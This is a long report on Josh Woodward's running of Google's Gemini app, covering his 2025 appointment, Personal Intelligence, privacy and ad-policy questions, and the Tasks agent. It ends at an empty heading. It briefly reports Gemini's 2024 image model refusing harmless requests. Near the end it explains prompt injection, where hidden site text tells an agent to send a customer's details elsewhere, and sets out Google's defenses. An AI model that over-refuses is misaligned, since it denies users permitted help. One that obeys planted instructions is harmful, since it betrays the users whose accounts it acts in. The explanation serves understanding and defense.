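# Josh Woodward's leadership of Google's Gemini app: the 2025 appointment, the stated goals and the results

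## How Josh Woodward came to run the Gemini app

The Gemini app is Google's AI chatbot for consumers. People use it on the web and on their phones to ask questions, draft text, make images and, increasingly, get errands done. Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, has run it since 2 April 2025. He took over from Sissie Hsiao, who had led the product from its start, and continued to head Google Labs, the unit for experimental AI products. McKay reported in *Josh Woodward, Head of Google Labs, Takes Charge of Gemini App* that OpenAI's ChatGPT drew roughly ten times the app's web traffic at the time. Woodward soon said the app should become a "personal, proactive and powerful" assistant.

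### The app and the models

"Gemini" is also Google's name for a family of AI models, trained systems that take in text, images or sound and generate answers. The app is one product that runs on these models. Google Search also uses them, and outside developers can build on them. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, called the app "a specific product that is separate from Search" and from Google's "underlying AI models".

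The app is older than the Gemini models. Google opened it to the public in March 2023 under the name Bard, and for nine months it ran on other Google models. In December 2023, Hsiao (2023) announced in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* that the first Gemini models were coming to Bard. Two months later, Google renamed the chatbot Gemini. Hsiao (2024) explained in *Bard becomes Gemini* that Bard's mission had always been to give people direct access to Google's models, so it made sense to name it after the best of them. The shared name has confused people ever since. For example, a 2025 Quartz article on Hsiao's work dated the chatbot's new name to December 2023, when only the models had it.

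Woodward runs the Gemini app, but other people at Google build the models. This matters a good deal when judging him, because a strong new model can help the app succeed with little contribution from him, and a late one can hold it back through no fault of his.

### Bard under Sissie Hsiao

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google researchers had pioneered the transformer, the network design that made such chatbots possible, but the technology was unpredictable and the company had kept its own chatbot experiments mostly secret, according to Albergotti's *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks* (2025). In December 2022 Google gave Hsiao a hundred days to build a competitor. She later described her instructions as "quality over speed, but fast". Hsiao had joined Google in 2006, worked on search, documents, analytics and advertising, and taken charge of Google Assistant,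 the older voice assistant, in 2021, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app gets new boss as it enters ‘chapter 2’*.

The speed showed in February 2023, when Google announced Bard with an advertisement in which the chatbot gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Quartz reported that Hsiao called it "an innocent mistake". On 21 March, Google began to let in users in the United States and Britain, and *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) described Bard as "an early experiment". The team had grown to several hundred people within months. The Information reported in 2023 that lawyers could review a new feature in a day, and that the team got a feature ready in a week when it might once have taken three months. Some staff found this pace invigorating, while others were startled by it.

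A worse embarrassment came in February 2024, three weeks after the app began generating images of people. When asked for Vikings, Nazis or the Pope, it produced women and people of color. Raghavan, then the senior vice president whose division included the app, blamed two faults. Google's engineers had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which is sensible for a prompt like "someone walking a dog", but they had not allowed for prompts where a range is plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than they intended and refused some harmless requests. Google switched off images of people. In a note to staff that Michigan Public (2024) reported, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the responses "completely unacceptable", said "we got it wrong", and promised structural changes and better launch procedures. The feature returned in August.

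That October, Pichai moved Hsiao's app team out of the division that also ran Search and Maps. The team joined Google DeepMind, the AI lab that builds the Gemini models, under its chief executive and co-founder, Demis Hassabis. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) said the move would help app staff and researchers hear from each other sooner, bring new models to the app faster, and make post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves) more efficient. Hsiao would report to Hassabis, according to Mobile World Live's *Google moves Gemini AI team to DeepMind*. The people working on Google Assistant for devices and the home moved to the hardware division.

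In March 2025, just before the leadership change, the app division also gained the product team of Project Astra, a DeepMind assistant project, and a new vice president of product from Meta, 9to5Google reported. Hsiao had told Quartz in December 2024 that Gemini would be "deeply personalized", would remember what users had told it and would act for them across Google's services, other companies' services and the web. Woodward would make a similar promise five months later, so he doesn't deserve all the credit for the idea, or all the blame if it disappoints.

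### The change of April 2025

Albergotti broke the news in Semafor on 2 April 2025, working from internal memos. Hassabis wrote that the change would "sharpen our focus on the next evolution of the Gemini app" and that Woodward would stay on as head of Google Labs. In her memo, Hsiao called her period in charge "chapter 1" of the Bard story and said she was optimistic about handing over to Woodward for "chapter 2". She would take a "short break" and then return to Google in another job. A company spokesperson confirmed to Reuters the same day that Hsiao was leaving the post immediately and planned to come back, and that Woodward would keep Labs (Singh and Cai, 2025, *Google Gemini executive Sissie Hsiao to step down*).

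That is about all Google said. The better-known explanation, that the AI race had shifted from models to the products built around them, is Albergotti's. He argues for it in a section of his article labelled as his own view, and he quotes neither Hassabis nor Hsiao on the point. It sounds like something from the memos because his opening sentence mentions both the shift and the change of leader, then ends with "according to memos reviewed by Semafor". His statement that Hassabis hoped Woodward would wrap "user-friendly products around sophisticated models" is also in his own words. 9to5Google reprinted that sentence directly below the quotation from Hassabis's memo and introduced it with "Specifically", so a hurried reader would take it for Hassabis's own.

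Albergotti's argument is still reasonable. The week before, Google had released Gemini 2.5, which he thought was arguably the best model in the world, but it got less attention than an OpenAI image generator that was spreading on social media. Companies such as Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, and Harvey, which makes one for lawyers, were building good businesses by packaging AI well. He wrote that Hsiao had been the right person to push a large, deliberate company to move like a startup, but that this transition was over and Google should now try many more things and see what worked.

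Woodward believed something similar. In an early 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *How Google Labs is Pushing the Frontier of AI Applications*, he described AI video as layers, with models at the bottom and tools above them, and said that "the real value, we think, is in this application layer". The appointment therefore fits Albergotti's theory, but that doesn't show that Hassabis made it for that reason. The passages quoted from the two memos contain no criticism of Hsiao's work, though the app was visibly behind ChatGPT.

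### Woodward's record at Google Labs

The Dinis Guarda YouTube Podcast Series puts Woodward's time at Google at more than sixteen years and lists Google Pay among the products he worked on. Google's biography page, *Josh Woodward*, credits him with helping to create Chromebooks, its inexpensive laptops, and to found Next Billion Users, which built products for people just coming online. That work involved getting technology to people who lacked it, which is useful experience for running a mass-market assistant. But he was an obvious candidate in 2025 because of his work at Labs.

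Google Labs had gone dormant before Clay Bavor, then a Google executive, restarted it around 2022. Woodward told Sequoia Capital that its leaders choose a broad area, such as the future of software development, and teams of four or five people look for a problem in it that real users have. The teams try to get from an idea to a product in users' hands in 50 to 100 days, and they don't plan several quarters ahead. Woodward told his product managers to ignore the usage dashboards early on, since the numbers were too small to mean anything, and to watch customers' eyes when they saw the product. He joked that Google's other dashboards didn't go as low as 10,000 weekly users, but Labs celebrated when a project reached that number and expected many projects to fail.

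NotebookLM answers questions about documents that the user uploads, and can also turn them into something like a podcast with two AI hosts. The project began in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when Bavor sent a cold email to Steven Johnson, the author of more than a dozen books, whom he and Woodward both admired. Johnson had spent decades looking for the perfect software for thinking, and Bavor asked whether he would come and build it with them. Google had no job category for an author in residence, so Woodward had to work one out with the personnel department. Woodward credits Johnson's respect for sources and citations with shaping the product, which keeps its answers tied to what the user has supplied.

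The podcast feature spread widely in the autumn of 2024. Pichai mentioned it at the start of the October memo that moved Hsiao's team into DeepMind, so he knew of Woodward's success when he was reorganizing the app. Labs originally planned to hand every successful project to a larger part of Google. It transferred two to DeepMind: AI Studio, where developers try out the Gemini models, and the service that connects developers' own software to those models. NotebookLM stayed in Labs, and Woodward wanted to see whether it could become its own business.

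Reporters also mentioned Woodward's work on Project Mariner, an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks in the Chrome browser by scrolling, clicking, typing and filling in forms. His team took it from idea to first users in 84 days and released it in December 2024. Woodward said it was accurate "sometimes" and fast "not at all yet." The most promising uses his team had heard about came from call centers and sales departments, and he was still asking interviewers whether they had found a good one for ordinary consumers. When he took over the Gemini app, Google had not yet released Mariner to all users.

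At Labs, Woodward had shown that he could find an appealing product in a new model's abilities, but he hadn't yet shown that he could run one at the Gemini app's scale. Labs started new products for small audiences who would tolerate flaws, and it could drop whatever failed after a hundred days. The Gemini app was already in wide use, and its mistakes had made international news. The figures for speed are also Woodward's own, given on a venture capital firm's podcast where he was inviting startups to get in touch. NotebookLM's popularity is better supported, since Pichai and Albergotti both vouch for it.

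### His position since the reorganisation of August 2026

Woodward still holds both jobs, and Google's biography page lists him as vice president for Google Labs and Google Gemini. Labs has kept producing experiments under him, which in September 2026 included an agent that helps households with their logistics and a studio for making songs. He also appears to have taken charge of AI Studio, though the evidence is thin. The title of an undated episode of the Dinis Guarda YouTube Podcast Series calls him vice president of Labs, Gemini and AI Studio, but Google's biography doesn't mention AI Studio. If the episode title is right, Woodward has regained a product that Labs started and then handed over. Google cancelled a planned phone version of AI Studio around the start of August 2026, according to *Google just canceled its AI Studio mobile app* (Sood, 2026).

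The leadership above Woodward has changed more than his own title. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that his responsibilities include model development, frontier research and "the Gemini app and developer teams". In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said his main concern was the "clearest possible path" to delivering Google's plans for Gemini.

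Google presented this as a chance for Hassabis to think about the long term, but reporters saw it as a sign that the company was having trouble with its models. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates, and Google's models trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, especially at writing code. Google released its first Gemini 4 model at the end of September. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving from the lab's base in London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed that and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research freedom.

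The change may have been smaller for the app than it looked. According to Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023, and Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year before his promotion. Kavukcuoglu had also been Google's chief AI architect since 2025, with the task of building Gemini into the company's products, and colleagues elsewhere in Google thought him more attuned to commercial needs than Hassabis. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. He therefore oversees both Woodward's app and the models it depends on.

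Neither Pichai nor Hassabis says in his memo who Woodward's manager is. Both mention a "Josh", evidently Woodward, alongside Kavukcuoglu, and Hassabis counts Woodward among DeepMind's executives. Hsiao reported to Hassabis when she ran the app, and Kavukcuoglu now oversees the app team, so Kavukcuoglu is most likely Woodward's manager for the app. The memos give even less indication of who manages his work at Labs, which Woodward described in 2025 as sitting outside Google's big product areas.

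## The stated goals and how personalization works

In May 2025, shortly before the Google I/O developer conference, Woodward announced that Google would build the "most personal, proactive, and powerful assistant". He had taken over the Gemini app a month earlier. According to 9to5Google's *Google wants Gemini to be your 'personal, proactive, and powerful' assistant*, he said a personal assistant "gets you" and would start from the user's past chats, then later draw on Gmail, Photos, Calendar, Search and YouTube. A proactive one would "offer insights and actions before you ask", and a powerful one "turns your ideas into action".

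The first two goals are fairly easy to check against the product, by seeing whether the assistant uses your email and whether it offers anything unprompted. "Powerful" is less precise, so it is harder to check.

### What "powerful" meant, and who got it free

9to5Google took "powerful" to refer to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model. Woodward expected a "new era of models" to bring a "new era of user experiences", and the site's example was Canvas. Canvas is a workspace in the app where people describe a document, quiz or small program and Gemini builds it. Google's I/O announcement, *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*, said people were using Canvas to make whole applications from simple descriptions. In practice, "powerful" meant a strong model and a convenient place to use it, and Woodward's team was responsible only for the workspace.

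Woodward also said that Google's infrastructure, especially its TPUs (the AI chips that Google designs itself), would let the company "make all this FREE for everyone to try, especially students". Pichai (2025), in *Google I/O 2025*, similarly argued that the chips helped Google offer faster models while prices fell. A company with its own chips can plausibly afford to give more away, but Pichai gave no figure for what a free user costs.

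The free offer was limited. At I/O, Google made the camera and screen-sharing features of Gemini Live, the app's voice mode, free for everyone on Android and iPhone. It offered college students in the United States, Brazil, Indonesia, Japan and Britain a free school year of its AI Pro plan, which otherwise cost $19.99 a month. It also introduced an Ultra plan at $249.99 a month and kept its new video generator, Veo 3, for that plan's American subscribers. Google made Gemini 2.5 Flash the app's new default model instead of the slower 2.5 Pro.

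### "Helpful" and Papercuts

Other executives soon repeated Woodward's three words. Hassabis told the I/O audience that "an AI that's personal, proactive and powerful" was Google's "ultimate goal for the Gemini app", according to Constellation Research's *Google I/O 2025* (2025). He connected this to DeepMind's older ambition to build a universal assistant that is "helpful in your everyday life", understands the user's situation and can plan and act on any device.

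Google calls nearly everything it makes "helpful", and the three adjectives are best read as ways to make Gemini helpful. Pichai introduced his I/O remarks as being about making AI "more helpful", then said the best way to do that was to make it useful "in your own reality", through personalization. Google later described its products as "not just helpful, but helpful to you". It gave no measure of helpfulness in any of these statements, so it's hard to say when it would have achieved this goal.

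Woodward gave a more ambitious reason for the goal in a late 2025 interview with Thomas, *Josh Woodward on Google's AI Revolution*. He said his team thought such assistants would raise society's productivity and creativity "10- to 100-fold", and could help people understand their goals and work on them in the background. He offered no evidence for the number.

His work on everyday usefulness was more modest. He told Thomas that since his first week he had set aside time to talk to people who loved the app and people who had stopped using it. He also runs a process called Papercuts, which deals with small irritations in the app, such as changing models in the middle of a conversation. The app offers several models, some faster and some better at hard problems, and people may realize only halfway through a chat that they picked the wrong one. People who use the app every day may well notice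 a fix for this sooner than a new model, though it doesn't make Gemini more personal or proactive.

### Memory of past chats

The simplest kind of personalization relies on what users tell the app, either by typing facts into its settings or by asking Gemini during a chat to remember something, such as a dietary restriction or a partner's name. In February 2025, before Woodward arrived, Google made Gemini able to recall earlier conversations for paying subscribers in English. Citron (2025) explained in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* that Gemini would find relevant old chats when needed, so that people didn't have to start again or search for a previous thread.

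In August 2025, Woodward's team added a setting that lets Gemini learn a user's preferences over time. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* gives the example of someone who has discussed a favorite comic book with Gemini and later asks for a birthday party theme "unique to me". The app might suggest a party based on their favorite character, with matching food and a photo booth. Without that memory, it would have to ask what the user likes or give a generic answer.

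Google turned this setting on by default. PPC Land's *Google Gemini now learns from your chats unless you turn it off* objected that Google did so without requiring explicit consent. Google said the default helps Gemini give more relevant answers and that users can turn it off at any time, but people who never open the settings haven't agreed to it.

Users can also delete old conversations or open a Temporary Chat, which stays out of their history. Google doesn't use these chats for personalization or to train its models, but keeps them for up to 72 hours. The memory feature arrived at different times in different places. 9to5Google (2025) reported that it was starting in "select countries" for both free and paying users, with Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area to follow. In Canada, though, it didn't reach all users until 2026, and Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized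 responses* described the original launch there as limited to paid subscribers.

### The Search history experiment

In March 2025, also before Woodward's appointment, Google tried personalizing Gemini's answers with a different source of information, the user's Search history. The user had to pick "Personalization (experimental)" from the model menu, let Gemini connect to their Search history, and have the account setting that saves their web activity turned on. Gemini then determined for each prompt whether past searches would improve the answer. Citron (2025), in *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps*, suggested asking "Where should I go on vacation this summer?" A user who had spent weeks searching for hiking boots might expect Gemini to recommend a trip to the mountains.

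A banner showed when the connection was active and included a link to end it. Gemini could also show whether it had used saved facts, past chats or Search history. Google excluded people under 18, work and school accounts, and users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. It asked for much clearer consent for this experiment than for the chat memory that followed in August, perhaps because a search history is more obviously sensitive.

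### From "pcontext" to Personal Intelligence

Woodward wanted to combine all these sources. In his May 2025 statement he said the team called the idea "pcontext", for personalized context, and was "testing it internally with our own info already". At I/O, Pichai promised that Gemini models would use such information only with the user's permission. In his example, a friend writes to ask about a road trip you once took, and Gemini searches your old emails and itineraries and drafts a reply in your usual style.

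Google released the public version for the Gemini app, called Personal Intelligence, on 14 January 2026. Woodward (2026) announced it in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* as a beta for paying subscribers in the United States, initially covering Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Google extended it to free users there in March, according to its *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026), and began rolling it out in Japan in April. By November 2026 people could also connect their contacts, calendar, documents, maps and Google Wallet, which can hold payment methods and information from linked financial accounts.

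Gemini 3, the generation in use at launch, could consider at most a million tokens at once (tokens are the small pieces into which a model breaks text and other input). *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that one person's emails and photos can exceed that limit many times over. Google's solution, called "context packing", first works out whether a question needs personal data. If it does, the model searches the connected apps, and the system selects the relevant pieces and gives the model only those. For a request like "restaurants near my hotel", Gemini would look through recent emails for the booking, check past restaurant reservations to learn what the user likes, and combine the two.

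Woodward illustrated the feature with a visit to a tire shop. Standing in line, he realized he didn't know the tire size for his 2019 Honda minivan, so he asked Gemini. He acknowledged that any chatbot could have found the size, but Gemini also drew on photos of family road trips to Oklahoma and suggested one option for daily driving and another for all-weather conditions, with ratings and prices. When he needed his license plate number at the counter, Gemini read it from a picture in his photo library. It also searched his Gmail to identify the van's trim.

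The license plate is the most convincing part of this story. The number was in his own photos, finding it saved him a walk to the parking lot, and he could easily have checked it. The tire suggestion is less convincing because a salesperson might have offered the same two options to anyone with a minivan. The story is also a single anecdote from the executive launching the product.

Personal Intelligence is off until the user turns it on and chooses which apps to connect. Gmail, Calendar, Drive and several other services are grouped as one item, Google Workspace, so someone who wants Gemini to use their calendar apparently has to connect their inbox too. Gemini is meant to list the sources it used, and the user can ask for them if it doesn't. The user can also correct it in the chat ("Remember, I prefer window seats"), regenerate an answer without personalization, or disconnect an app.

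### Wrong guesses about the user

Woodward warned in the launch post that Gemini would sometimes get people wrong. It might see hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course and conclude that he loves golf, when he is only there because he loves his son. It might also miss a divorce. Venkatachary listed more of these errors:

- Gemini may give one interest too much weight, and plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them.
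- It may mistake a gift for a preference, and recommend heavy metal concerts to someone who once bought tickets for a brother.
- It may treat a receipt as the end of the story, and suggest the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day.
- It may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner who has left.

Most of these are just annoying, though the last could be painful. They all happen because emails and photos record what happened in a person's life but often not why, so Gemini has to infer the reason. More data won't necessarily help, since a thousand golf photos would only make the wrong conclusion look stronger.

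Google's main remedy is to let users correct the app, but its list of errors includes missed corrections. For example, a user may say that they don't usually eat steak and get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Google also says Gemini aims not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though it will discuss them if asked. All of this comes from Google's own testing. The company didn't publish how often the errors occur, and there doesn't appear to be an independent test of Personal Intelligence that measures this.

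### Privacy and the data Google already holds

Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026) described the data that Personal Intelligence uses as an "extensive digital paper trail". Google's help page *About personalization with Connected Apps* says the company uses this data to create "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". Depending on the user's settings, Google infers from their photos who matters to them and where they have been, partly by matching their face with locations and times. The friends and relatives who appear in those photos and emails have no setting of their own to turn this off.

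Google's best-known assurance is that Gemini doesn't train "directly" on anyone's Gmail inbox or photo library. In the launch post, Woodward said Google trains on "limited info", such as prompts and responses, after taking steps to filter or obscure personal details. Venkatachary's paper, from the same month, has a longer list that includes summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from the user's data to help answer a prompt. According to the help page, the "summary" of a short or especially relevant email may be the full email. So Google can train on the full text of a message without training on the whole inbox. Users can prevent this by turning off Keep Activity, if they know it affects training. Disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete anything already in the user's Gemini history.

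Woodward responded to general worries about privacy by saying that the data "already lives at Google securely", so people don't have to send it anywhere new. He called this "a key differentiator". It's a fair point about security, since every extra company with a copy of your email could also lose it. It's also a large commercial advantage, because Google has spent two decades collecting email, photos and searches for other purposes, and a rival without those services has to persuade people to hand over the same material. 9to5Google had noted in May 2025 that Google was "uniquely positioned" in this respect. The advantage doesn't depend on Woodward's team building a better assistant, although they still had to make the data useful.

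For years Google's privacy policy ruled out personalized ads based on content from Gmail, Drive or Photos. On 16 October 2026 Google added an exception for people who make that content available to Google services that support such ads. The exception mainly concerns AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, which has its own version of Personal Intelligence. Google had stopped scanning Gmail to target ads in 2017, and the new wording appears to be the first since then to allow any use of inbox content for ads, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026). The objection, as Sood (2026) explains in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*, is that someone may be happy for Google to use their information to answer a question but not to choose ads.

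Google replied that connecting apps is optional and that ads won't be based directly on the inbox or photo library. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (anoni.net community, 2026) compares that reply with Google's help page for Search. On that page, Google says Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from email and photos to personalize results, and adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads". Advertisers don't see the inbox, and Google excludes sensitive categories such as health and religion from ad targeting. Still, the argument that connecting is optional is weaker for people who connected their accounts early, because in March 2026 Google was keeping AI Mode free of ads for connected users "for now" and said it expected this to change.

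Shah (2026) reports in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?* that Google doesn't use the data people share with the Gemini app for ads, and that people can disconnect Gmail from Search while leaving it connected to Gemini. That separation may not last for everyone, because Schenck (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*, that Google would soon let people connect the Gemini app to AI Mode, where personalized ads are allowed.

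## Proactive help, acting for the user, and the risks

In May 2025, Woodward promised a proactive assistant that would offer things "before you ask". Google has since used "proactive" for two different abilities. One is offering something unasked, such as a morning summary of the day's urgent emails. The other is carrying out an errand with little supervision after the user asks for it, such as booking a car repair. Errands need much stronger safeguards because a botched one can waste money or commit someone to an appointment they didn't want, while a useless suggestion wastes only a few seconds. Errands also account for most of what Google launched under this goal up to November 2026.

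### Offering help unasked

Google gave one small example of proactive help in its May 2025 I/O announcement, saying that Gemini would "proactively" follow a practice quiz with another on whatever the student had found difficult. This was available to every Gemini user, but they had to ask for the first quiz.

Daily Brief, which Google announced at I/O in May 2026, is much closer to what Woodward had described. The Next Web's *Gemini gets a morning routine, a new look, and an AI agent* (2026) describes it as a morning digest that draws on the user's inbox, calendar and task list, puts the most pressing items first and suggests next steps. American subscribers to Google's AI Plus, Pro and Ultra plans began getting it the day it was announced. Its advantage over a chatbot is that people don't need to know what to ask. But it has to guess what matters to them, much as Personal Intelligence does,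 and a wrong guess may be harder to spot than a bad restaurant recommendation, because users may never find out that the digest left out an important email.

Google's agent can also monitor an inbox and calendar or schedule digests of industry news, as Espósito (2026) suggests in *5 clever ways Gemini can automate everyday tasks*. This combines proactive help with acting for the user, since the user sets up the job once and Gemini then reports back without further prompting.

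### From Agent Mode to Tasks

In May 2025, Google announced Agent Mode, its first promise that Gemini would take on whole errands. The user would state an objective, and Gemini would work out the steps and complete them by browsing the web, doing research and using the person's Google apps. Google said this would take "minimal oversight from you". It offered early access to subscribers of its new Ultra plan, available only in the United States, and said the feature would arrive on desktop "soon".

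Two months earlier, Woodward had explained why minimal oversight was difficult. His team's browser agent, Project Mariner, had trouble finding the exact point on a screen to click. He expected better models to fix much of that, and he expected each lab to release four to seven new versions that year. He thought working out when people want to be involved was "more of a human thing". He told Sequoia Capital that one person might want to hear about every purchase, while another might be "okay for $5 but nothing more than that". Mariner had only "very blunt" rules, such as never buying anything, and he considered finer controls an unsolved problem.

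In May 2026 Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent that works across Gmail, Docs and other connected services. It runs on Google's computers, so it can keep working after the user locks their phone or closes their laptop. According to The Next Web, trusted testers were to get it that week and Ultra subscribers in the US the week after. Google also cut the price of Ultra from $250 a month to $100.

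For its first months, Spark was separate from the main chat. Li (2026) reported in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* that on 12 October Google put "Chat" and "Task" buttons just above the text box. "Task" was a plainer name for Spark. At that point, Google's announcement named only Pro and Ultra subscribers as users.

Five weeks later, on 17 November, Google made Tasks free in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Woodward (2026) announced the change in *Put Gemini to work for you* and said it would reach "hundreds of millions of people". The free version runs on a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Eighteen months earlier, the cheapest way to get a Google agent had been a $249.99 subscription.

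The free version offers less outside the United States. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Google said a set of "advanced features" would start in the United States but never listed them. According to Google's footnotes, Gemini can phone businesses only in the United States, and not in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska. Giving it instructions by text message requires an American number and an eligible carrier, and email forwarding is also starting in the United States. Google didn't say where people could use the new payment system. A free user in Japan can therefore give Gemini a task, but can't have it make the phone call in Woodward's main example.

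### Booking a car service

Woodward's example began when the check engine light came on in his family's 2019 Honda Odyssey, presumably the same minivan that had needed tires in January. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) recounts what happened next:

1. Woodward asked Gemini to call the two nearest dealerships and book a service appointment early on Friday.
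2. Gemini found the dealerships on Google Maps.
3. It called both at once and waited through the hold music.
4. When the call began at the dealership's end, it said right away that it was an AI.
5. It booked a time and added the appointment to Woodward's calendar.

All this took less than five minutes. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*, adds that the chosen time did not conflict with anything already in his Google Calendar.

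This is a good errand to delegate because few people enjoy being on hold, the request was specific, and a call to the dealership could have corrected the time if Gemini had misheard it. But Gemini wasn't proactive in the sense Woodward first used the word, since he noticed the light, decided that the car needed a dealership, and chose the day before Gemini made the call.

The phone calls also rely on an older technology, Duplex, which Google introduced in 2018 to talk to local businesses by phone. Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* explains that Duplex has worked behind the scenes in many Google products since then, and that Tasks now includes it. Woodward's team has added the ability to go from one request to a map search, two phone calls and a calendar entry without the user having to connect them. That's convenient, and it's the sort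 of packaging Woodward was known for at Labs.

His other two examples were simpler. In one, Gemini went through past statements after a surprising electricity bill of $389 and attributed it to the heat pump, which was switching on at around 4 p.m., when power was most expensive. An electricity bill can show heavy use in the late afternoon, but it doesn't normally show which appliance caused it, so Gemini either had other information or made a plausible guess. The subheading of Woodward's post said Gemini could "pay the bills", but in this example it only analyzed one.

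Gemini also bought him a USB-C charger. It compared several, asked what wattage and color he wanted, found a $10 discount code and paid through Google Pay. The questions matter more than the discount, because an agent that asks about wattage before buying is less likely to order something useless, even if asking takes a little more of the user's time.

As in January, these are an executive's stories about his own product, and he presumably didn't pick the errands that went wrong. "While we've tested tasks extensively to minimize mistakes," Woodward wrote, "we haven't eliminated all of them", and he asked people to report problems with a thumbs-down. That could mean one failure in ten errands or one in a thousand, a difference that would decide whether most people should use the agent. Neither Steele's coverage nor AndroidGuys' *Gemini Tasks Goes Free, Bringing Calls, Appointments, and Purchases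 to More Users* (2026) establishes the failure rate, because both relay Google's announcement without testing the agent. AndroidGuys sensibly proposes judging it by how much work it finishes correctly, including the details that would otherwise send someone back to the phone.

### Hostile instructions

An agent that reads web pages and emails is exposed to what security researchers call prompt injection, a risk that ordinary programs mostly don't face. A language model receives both the user's request and a page's contents as text, and it can mistake text on the page for the user's instructions. A criminal could hide a sentence on a shopping site telling any AI that reads it to send the customer's details elsewhere, and the model might follow that instruction. In June, Caswell (2026) reported in *Google Gemini security flaw lets hackers hijack your Android phone via WhatsApp* that a cybersecurity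 firm had found such a flaw in Gemini on Android, which attackers could exploit through messages.

Google's main defense is to look for malicious instructions in outside content before Gemini acts on them. It also uses Safe Browsing, its service for detecting dangerous websites. These filters should stop many attacks, but attackers can keep rewording their instructions until one gets through, and a trustworthy site may have a comment or review that contains malicious instructions.

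If a hostile instruction gets through, isolation limits the damage. Google runs each person's tasks in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the hardware keeps separate from others, and never shares it between accounts. According to Newsroom America, Google's security teams regularly attack this setup to look for weaknesses. The separation should keep a malicious download away from other customers and from the user's own phone or laptop. It does less to protect the user's email or shopping accounts. Gemini needs access to those to do its job, so a hijacked agent could send a damaging email even if the virtual machine is secure.

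Gemini can hand the browser to the user for a sensitive sign-in. In the United States, on the web and Android, Google's password manager can also fill in a login that the user has approved without exposing the password to the AI model. A hidden instruction therefore can't make the model reveal that password. Once the agent is signed in, though, it can still take actions in the account.

### Mistakes with money

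Most failures will probably be mistakes rather than the work of criminals. For example, Gemini may misinterpret a request and order two chargers when the user asked it to compare two.

The best protection against this is for Gemini to ask first. Google designed it to pause before important steps such as clicking "Buy", and a separate check reviews consequential actions. Steele reports that Gemini needs a person's approval before it gives out payment or private account information. A user who reads the confirmation carefully will catch the second charger, but someone who has approved thirty purchases without a problem may not read the next confirmation. AndroidGuys also notes that users can approve a purchase in advance, which saves time but removes their last chance to spot the mistake. Google's separate check could help there, but it may also misinterpret the original request if that was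 ambiguous.

Users can also set a hard spending cap, which answers the $5 problem that Woodward raised in March 2025. It's probably the easiest safeguard to understand, because it limits how much Gemini can spend even if every other safeguard fails. It doesn't help Gemini choose well below the limit, so someone with a $50 cap can still end up with a $49 charger that doesn't fit.

When Gemini pays with a supported card, it uses a digital token in place of the card number, under a system called the Agent Payments Protocol, so a thief who breaks into the shop's records shouldn't find the real number. Visa and Mastercard support this now, and American Express plans to. Customers keep their card's usual purchase protections, and receipts go to Google Wallet. The tokens don't prevent unwise or mistaken purchases, however, and customers still have to return a mistaken order to the shop.

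These controls are a clear improvement on Mariner's ban on buying anything, but they require more of the user's attention than the promised "minimal oversight" suggests. An assistant that asks before every important step is safer but saves less time. If it never asks, the result depends on how well it interprets the request. Letting users choose the cap and the approvals seems the right compromise, as long as most people look at the settings.

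### Businesses that don't want the call

When Gemini phones a dealership, the person who answers hasn't agreed to talk to an AI. Gemini discloses that it is an AI at the start of the call, which is fairer than pretending to be human, and Google lets businesses opt out of the calls at any time. But the business has to make the effort to opt out, and neither measure makes the booking more accurate.

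Opting out could become a larger problem for Google than for the businesses that do it. Steele notes that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from shopping on its site and that United Airlines has announced a policy restricting AI agents on its platform. Neither case was specifically about Gemini, but a personal assistant that can't use a large retailer or airline can't do many of its most useful errands. Some sites already require the user to finish the last step by hand. Google says it is working with major websites and security companies to help the web adapt, so Woodward's goal depends partly on businesses that may have good reasons to refuse.

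### Woodward on risk

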